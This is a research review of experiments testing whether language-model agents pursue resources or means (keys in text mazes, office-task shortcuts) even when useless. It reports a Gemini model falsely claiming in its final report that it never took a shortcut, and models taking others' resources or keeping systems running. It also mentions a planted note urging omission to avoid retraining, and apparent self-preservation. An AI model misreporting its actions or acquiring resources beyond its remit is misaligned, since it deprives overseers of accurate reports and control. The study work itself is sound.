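| Study | Agent receives a goal | Useful means in training | Cost of obtaining the object at test | Record of what the agent obtained |
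|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borsa and colleagues, 3D room | Yes | None, since the objects were goals | Penalties under some goals | Total reward only |
| Brown and Young, mazes | No | None, since the objects were goals | None set by the researchers | First object reached |
| Lifshitz and colleagues, Minecraft | Yes | Wood, for the players it imitated | Lost time at most | Number of logs |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, Keys and Chests | No | Keys | Lost time | Average number of keys held |

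None of the four compares the means with a neutral object whose role changes between training runs, raises the cost step by step to find a break-even point, or offers a new way to obtain the means. They also provide little evidence about the other convergent means, because none gives an agent a goal for which information or open options are no longer useful.

A few changes to the 3D room would fill the gap. TVs could be placed in glass cases that open only for an agent carrying a hat, while balls stay in the open. Hats would earn no reward, but most training goals would reward TVs, so the agent would need a hat to reach them. A held-out goal could then reward only balls and subtract 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 points for each hat. The room and the effect of every action would stay the same, and balloons, which never opened anything, could serve as the neutral object. The researchers would need to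 record the number of hats and balloons as well as total reward. Borsa and colleagues ran their main comparison ten times, so it should be practical to repeat the training often enough to see whether a drive forms regularly.

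## Language-model agents offered useless keys and shortcuts

In two experiments from 2026, researchers offered language models something that was useful in one version of a task and useless in another. A model in a maze still picked up a key in about one run in six when the key no longer opened anything. Ten models doing office work almost never took a shortcut when it no longer helped them. Both studies compare the same behavior when it is useful and when it isn't, but neither is the missing experiment, because neither team trained its models on known goals.

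### A key with no door

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on mazes written as text, with one symbol per square. The model chose one step at a time and had to reach the exit in as few steps as possible, with a limit of 30. The first maze had a key and a locked door that blocked the way. The second had the key but no door. The third had two equally short paths to the exit, with a useless key on one of them, and the researchers also ran it without the key. They collected about 100 runs of each version.

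| Maze | Reached the exit | Optimal moves | Took the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked door, key needed | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| No door, key useless | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17.0% |
| Two equal paths, useless key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| Two equal paths, no key | 75.5% | 74.3% | No key to take |

Removing the door cut the pickup rate from 100 percent to 17 percent, so the model usually took the key's usefulness into account. It is unclear why the model still picked up the key 17 percent of the time.

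Some of the pickups could be accidental, because the model picks up the key just by entering its square. Agents in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes crossed an invisible object about as often as the model picked up the key, though the different layout of Arghal and colleagues' maze could make accidents rarer. Arghal and colleagues did not run the doorless maze without its key, and they do not report how many extra steps each pickup took.

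They report that 75 percent of the model's non-optimal moves went toward the key. That figure alone is not strong evidence that the key attracted the model, because the share expected from random mistakes depends on the layout. In a corridor with the exit ahead and the key behind, every wrong step goes toward the key. In an open room with the key diagonally behind the agent, two of the three possible wrong moves do. The right comparison is with the share of wrong moves toward the same square when it is empty.

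There were also few wrong moves, since an average of 97.2 percent of moves were optimal. The share of optimal moves varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 11.1 percentage points, so a few bad runs probably produced many of the mistakes. A single run in which the agent wandered near the key until the step limit could noticeably change the 75 percent figure.

### Two equally short paths

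In the two-path maze, taking the key required no detour. The published percentages are consistent with 98 runs, 66 of which (67 percent) ended with the key. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent interval for that share is about 58 to 76 percent, which excludes the 50 percent expected if the model were equally likely to take either path.

However, a model might favor one path even without a key, for example because it tends to go right before going down. The keyless runs could show this, but the published results do not include the share that passed through the square where the key would have been. If that share was 50 percent, the key raised it by 17 percentage points, but if it was 65 percent, the key made almost no difference. Arghal and colleagues have released their runs from the first two mazes, but their list of data sets includes none from the two-path maze, so other researchers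 cannot calculate the share from the released runs.

In a separate test, the researchers rotated, reflected and otherwise transformed ordinary mazes and found no significant change in performance. This test cannot replace the missing baseline, because a model can do equally well in a maze and its mirror image and still prefer one of two equally good routes.

They also compared the squares the model visited with and without the key. The two sets overlapped by 65.6 percent on average, which they interpret as a substantial effect of the key. But the model samples its answers, so two runs in the same keyless maze would differ too. If the two paths share only their ends, an agent that ignored the key and picked a path at random would average only a little over 50 percent overlap. The 65.6 percent figure doesn't show that the key changed the route.

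The evidence that the key made the model less successful is also weak. The difference between 71.4 and 75.5 percent is four runs out of 98. Even if the key turned success into failure in four pairs of runs and never did the reverse, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result one time in eight.

The model also failed in about a quarter of the keyless runs, so some of the pickups may have happened in runs where it was lost. Counting pickups only in successful runs would be more informative.

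### How the prompt described keys

The prompt gave the model reasons to pay attention to keys even where there was no door. Besides the note about fetching the key first and the sample grid with a key and a door, a legend described K as a key that "can unlock doors". At every step, a line also stated whether the model was carrying the key, which suggests that having it matters. A careful reader could still work out that the key was useless, because the instructions linked it to doors and asked for the fewest steps.

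Gerson and Aditya, who have built more than 20 environments for studying why models behave as they do, advise checking whether an environment suggests both an action and a justification for it. In one of their environments, a model had to report on every file in a folder. One file was a note, supposedly from an earlier copy of the model, which advised leaving the note out of the report to avoid retraining. If the model left it out, the researchers could not tell whether it would have done so without the suggestion. The maze prompt has a milder form of this problem because it describes fetching the key and gives a reason to do so, although the reason applies only when a door is in the way.

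Changing the prompt would test its influence. The companion post *Why did my model do that* calls this the most effective way its researchers found to check a hypothesis, but warns that it can be hard to know what the change has altered. For example, deleting the explanation of keys would remove both a nudge to collect them and the information that keys only open doors. It would be cleaner to keep the explanation, add that this maze has no doors, and remove the status line in a separate condition.

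### What the activation probes add

Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity in ordinary mazes with no keys. They trained probes to identify what was in each square. A two-layer probe was right about 70 percent of the time, while a linear one did much worse. The probes usually placed the agent and the exit near their true positions, but were less reliable about walls.

The researchers compared the model's activity before and after it reasoned about its next step. Reasoning made the map harder to decode, with accuracy falling from 75 to 60 percent. A separate decoder correctly predicted the next move 41.5 percent of the time before reasoning and 66.5 percent after, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

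None of this shows how the model represents a useless key, because the probes could only label a square as the agent, the exit, a wall, open space or outside the maze.

Researchers could still use the existing probes to investigate that question by applying them to the doorless maze and checking whether they label the key's square as the exit. A positive result would need a control with a neutral symbol, because a probe trained without keys must still give the key one of the five labels.

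A signal that a probe can detect may also have little influence on what the model does. The researchers replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a maze in which the agent or the exit was somewhere else. Replacing it in one layer at a time did not change the next move in any of 456 runs, although replacing it in all layers at once always did. If a probe found a sign of attraction to keys, researchers would therefore need to change that activity and see whether the model stopped taking keys.

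### Shortcuts that stop being useful

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested ten models on seven office and computing tasks. Each task had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The shortcuts included using resources meant for someone else and keeping a system running past its planned end. A program checked the final state of the files and services, so the score did not depend on how a model described its actions.

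The two versions that permit the shortcut, F and G, matter most here. The official procedure works in both.

| Version | Rules on the shortcut | Helps with the task | Runs in which models took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | Permitted | Yes | 17 of 210 (8.1%) |
| G | Permitted | No | 1 of 210 (0.5%) |

The difference is 7.6 percentage points. The counts are inferred from the total of 86 shortcuts in the experiment and the differences between versions that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report, since only one set of counts matches both.

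If the models had a drive to gather resources regardless of their use, they should have taken the shortcut in G as well, unless the drive was too weak to justify a few extra commands. They took it in G only once, and even that case may not reflect such a drive. The researchers had language models review the records of all 86 cases. The review raised doubts about only three, none from F or G, and classed the rest, including the one in G, as attempts to complete the task. The model in G may have mistakenly believed that the shortcut would help.

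The 17 to 1 ratio is weaker evidence than it appears, because the models rarely took the shortcut even when it was both useful and permitted. They had little need to, since they completed 98.9 percent of the tasks in which the official procedure was open. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts in any version, so the fact that they took none in G is little evidence of whether they respond to usefulness.

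Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts, and three tasks accounted for 73. The 17 cases in F may therefore come from a few models and tasks, which makes it harder to generalize from the comparison.

Version F had a flaw in at least one task, where a colleague's note still described the shortcut as outside the approved procedure. In one run of that task, Gemini 3.1 Pro took the shortcut, concluded that it had misread the rules, restored what it had changed and finished by the official route. It then claimed in its final report that it had never taken the shortcut. This run counts as one of the 17.

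Another possible problem, concerning G, is that models may read a statement that the shortcut is irrelevant to success as advice to leave it alone. For at least one task, the researchers describe a policy document that can include such a statement. This reduces the chance that the model mistakenly believes the shortcut helps, as a test for a residual drive requires. A version that lets the model discover the same fact from the state of the system would separate the two effects.

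### Judging the two designs

Gerson and Aditya propose five principles for environments that test a model's motives. The behavior should have several plausible causes and should not be easy to predict from models' known tendencies. The instructions should have one clear meaning, the environment should not push the model toward the behavior, and the setting should be realistic. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues adopted all five when they designed their tasks.

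The first principle needs some adjustment for a drive test. Gerson and Aditya want cases with uncertain causes so they can practice investigating them, while an experimenter testing for a drive wants to finish with as few remaining explanations as possible.

The maze satisfies the second principle poorly, because a language model's tendency to go after keys is easy to predict from its training text. It would be more surprising for a model to take a colleague's budget for no purpose, so even a few clear cases in version G would have deserved close study.

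Both studies stated the main task clearly, but neither tested whether a clearer statement would change the results for the useless key or shortcut. Gerson and Aditya's results suggest that it could. OpenAI's o3 scored 50 percent or lower in 31.6 percent of runs on a version of the arithmetic test that had appeared to reveal self-preservation in DeepSeek R1. The rate fell to zero after they clarified what the user wanted.

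The office tasks are more realistic than the mazes, where a model may treat an object as part of a puzzle it is meant to solve. Gerson and Aditya describe a similar problem in a guessing game whose code revealed where the answer was. Some models read the answer, perhaps because they thought the leak was a deliberate clue.

Models can still recognize realistic tasks as tests. In 11 of the 1,680 office runs, the model clearly wrote that it might be under evaluation, and in ten of those it did not take the shortcut. Other models may have suspected a test without saying so. The tasks also had no real users and no lasting consequences.

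The office tasks are better protected against misleading cues, but the maze is better suited to measuring a drive because the length of the detour shows how much effort the key requires. In an office task, it is much harder to measure the effort a few extra commands require of a model, or to increase that effort in equal steps. Neither study varied the effort required, so neither shows at what point an agent would stop pursuing a useless resource.

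### Why the results differ

In both studies, most of the behavior disappeared once it stopped being useful. Pickups of the key fell from 100 to 17 percent, a reduction of 83 percent, and use of the shortcut fell from 8.1 to 0.5 percent, a reduction of 94 percent. These relative reductions are more alike than the raw figures, but the comparison is rough because the model could not leave the first maze without the key, while the shortcut in F was only helpful.

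Several differences could explain why more of it remained in the maze.

| | Useless key | Useless shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Nothing on one of two equal paths, or some extra steps | Extra commands |
| Instructions | Explained keys and reported whether the model had one | Stated the task without pointing out the shortcut |
| Models | GPT-OSS-20B on low reasoning effort | Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
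| What counted | Entering the key's square for any reason | Carrying out the shortcut |

The last difference may matter most, because a model can pick up a key with one careless step but is unlikely to transfer a budget by accident. The measure of moves toward the key is even more sensitive, because it also counts detours that the model abandoned. The office program had no equivalent measure, so a model that studied a useless shortcut at length and rejected it would get the same score as one that never noticed it.

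The choice of model could matter too. GPT-OSS-20B made many navigation errors in the two-path maze, and the researchers kept its reasoning effort low because at higher settings it often failed to finish reasoning about large, dense mazes. Running GPT-OSS-20B on versions F and G, and the office models in the doorless maze, would show how much of the contrast comes from the models rather than the tasks.

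### What the studies can show about training

Neither team knows which goals its models pursued in training, or how often keys, budgets or extra running time helped achieve those goals. This uncertainty limits the two results in different ways.

The maze study shows that a model can pick up a useless key even when its instructions ask for the shortest route. It cannot show that rewards created this tendency, because the model may have learned to associate keys with doors from its training text, or may have followed cues in the prompt. Gopher may have followed such cues when it asked a needless question, by copying its worked examples.

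The office study gives an upper estimate of how often those ten models take useless shortcuts in those seven tasks. If all 210 runs in G were independent, the upper end of the 95 percent interval would be about 2.6 percent. A low rate has several possible explanations. Training may never have rewarded similar shortcuts, or later safety training may have taught the models to avoid them whether or not they had a drive. Training may also have rewarded such shortcuts without creating a drive, and only this explanation would be evidence against the idea that rewarding a means creates a lasting desire for it.

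Both studies also changed the environment while keeping the goal the same. The model in the maze still had to reach the exit after the door disappeared, and the office models still had to finish the same task when the shortcut stopped helping. The seven office tasks have different goals, but each has its own shortcut, so they can't show whether a model seeks the same means under many goals.

The weights of GPT-OSS-20B are public, so researchers could add the missing training themselves. They could train one copy on goals that require an object with an invented name, and another on goals where the object is present but never needed. Both copies would have had the same earlier training, so if the first consistently took the object more often under new goals that made it useless, the added training would be responsible.
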